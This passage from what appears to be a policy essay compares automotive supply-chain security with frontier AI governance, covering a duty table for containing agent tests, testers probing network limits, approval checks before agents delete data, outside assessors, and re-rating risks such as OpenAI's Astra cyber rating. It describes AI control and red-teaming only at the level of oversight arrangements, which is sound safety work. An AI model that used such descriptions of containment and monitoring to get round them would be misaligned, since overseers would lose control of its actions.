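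| Contain tests | Lists what agents must not reach | Enforces the network limits | Tries to break them | Not involved |
| Protect live data | States which actions need approval | Not involved | Tests whether the agent asks for approval | Issues narrow tokens and keeps separate backups |
| Handle a new model version | Announces it with its test results | Checks that the limits still suffice | Repeats the key tests | Tests it before switching |
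| Report an incident | Informs affected parties within a day | Preserves records | Publishes after an agreed delay | Reports unexpected actions |

OpenAI and Anthropic already have parts of this in place. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy. Anthropic would also give outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days to comment publicly. Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from the public version, or when the Trust asks for a review.

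Drafting these agreements could take months, as it does for suppliers of car parts. A developer can negotiate individually with its host, its testers and its largest customers, but other customers would need standard terms. The supplier also has more bargaining power than in the car industry. A carmaker dictates terms to a steering supplier, whereas a small firm that builds on a frontier model usually accepts the developer's terms. Standard terms may therefore assign most duties to the firm that knows least about the model. Regulators or large customers could counter this by insisting on a minimum set of developer duties, such as advance notice of model changes.

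Secrecy is easier to accommodate. Developers have good reasons to hide weights, training methods and working attacks, and under the German carmakers' template, customers can already read sensitive documents on site without taking copies. Developers still have to disclose the assumptions that others rely on, for example that the agent asks before it deletes anything.

Contracts don't protect companies that haven't signed them, such as Hugging Face, which was attacked during another company's test. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers give affected outsiders a channel for reporting incidents and coordinate with them as part of the response. This requires few resources and doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power.

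### Re-rating risks when capabilities change

A carmaker re-rates a risk when someone publishes an easier attack, but an AI developer often has to do so because of its own next model. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the model line that includes GPT-6.1 Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

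OpenAI acted on the possibility before confirming it. Had it waited, the model would have run for more than three weeks under safeguards meant for a weaker one. OpenAI is similarly cautious in its governance framework, where it treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound because better tools or prompting may reveal more.

Such a procedure needs a list of everything that relies on the old rating. The evaluation team would announce the change. The security team would use the list to find every isolation measure, token and monitoring rule designed for the weaker model, and the safety team would reopen the parts of the safety case that depend on them. Without the list, engineers would have to search for these dependencies while the model is running. It would also help to let either the safety or the security team raise a rating alone, but require both to agree before lowering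 it.

False alarms are the main drawback, because a cautious rating can halt work on a model that turns out to be harmless. Teams may also hesitate to raise a rating if they know it will stop their colleagues' experiments. Deciding in advance what each rating triggers leaves less room for argument, and a narrow first response, such as cutting off internet access, disrupts less than stopping all work.

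A harder objection is that the developer assesses its own work, whereas authorities can withdraw a carmaker's approvals under UN Regulation 155. AISI advises frontier developers on best practice and does not seek to impose requirements, though its advice could later inform formal standards. The US agencies' incident practices are voluntary too. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. In the meantime, about once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. That review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were right, much as an Automotive SPICE rating does not assess whether the product is secure.

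Until an outside authority can refuse approval, developers could adopt the independence that ISO 26262 expects at ASIL D. The people who confirm a capability rating would have their own budget and report to the board instead of to the head of research. Embedded assessors could also repeat the tests that decide the rating and publish any disagreement. Both measures would make it harder to overrule a bad result quietly, though neither can force a company to stop.
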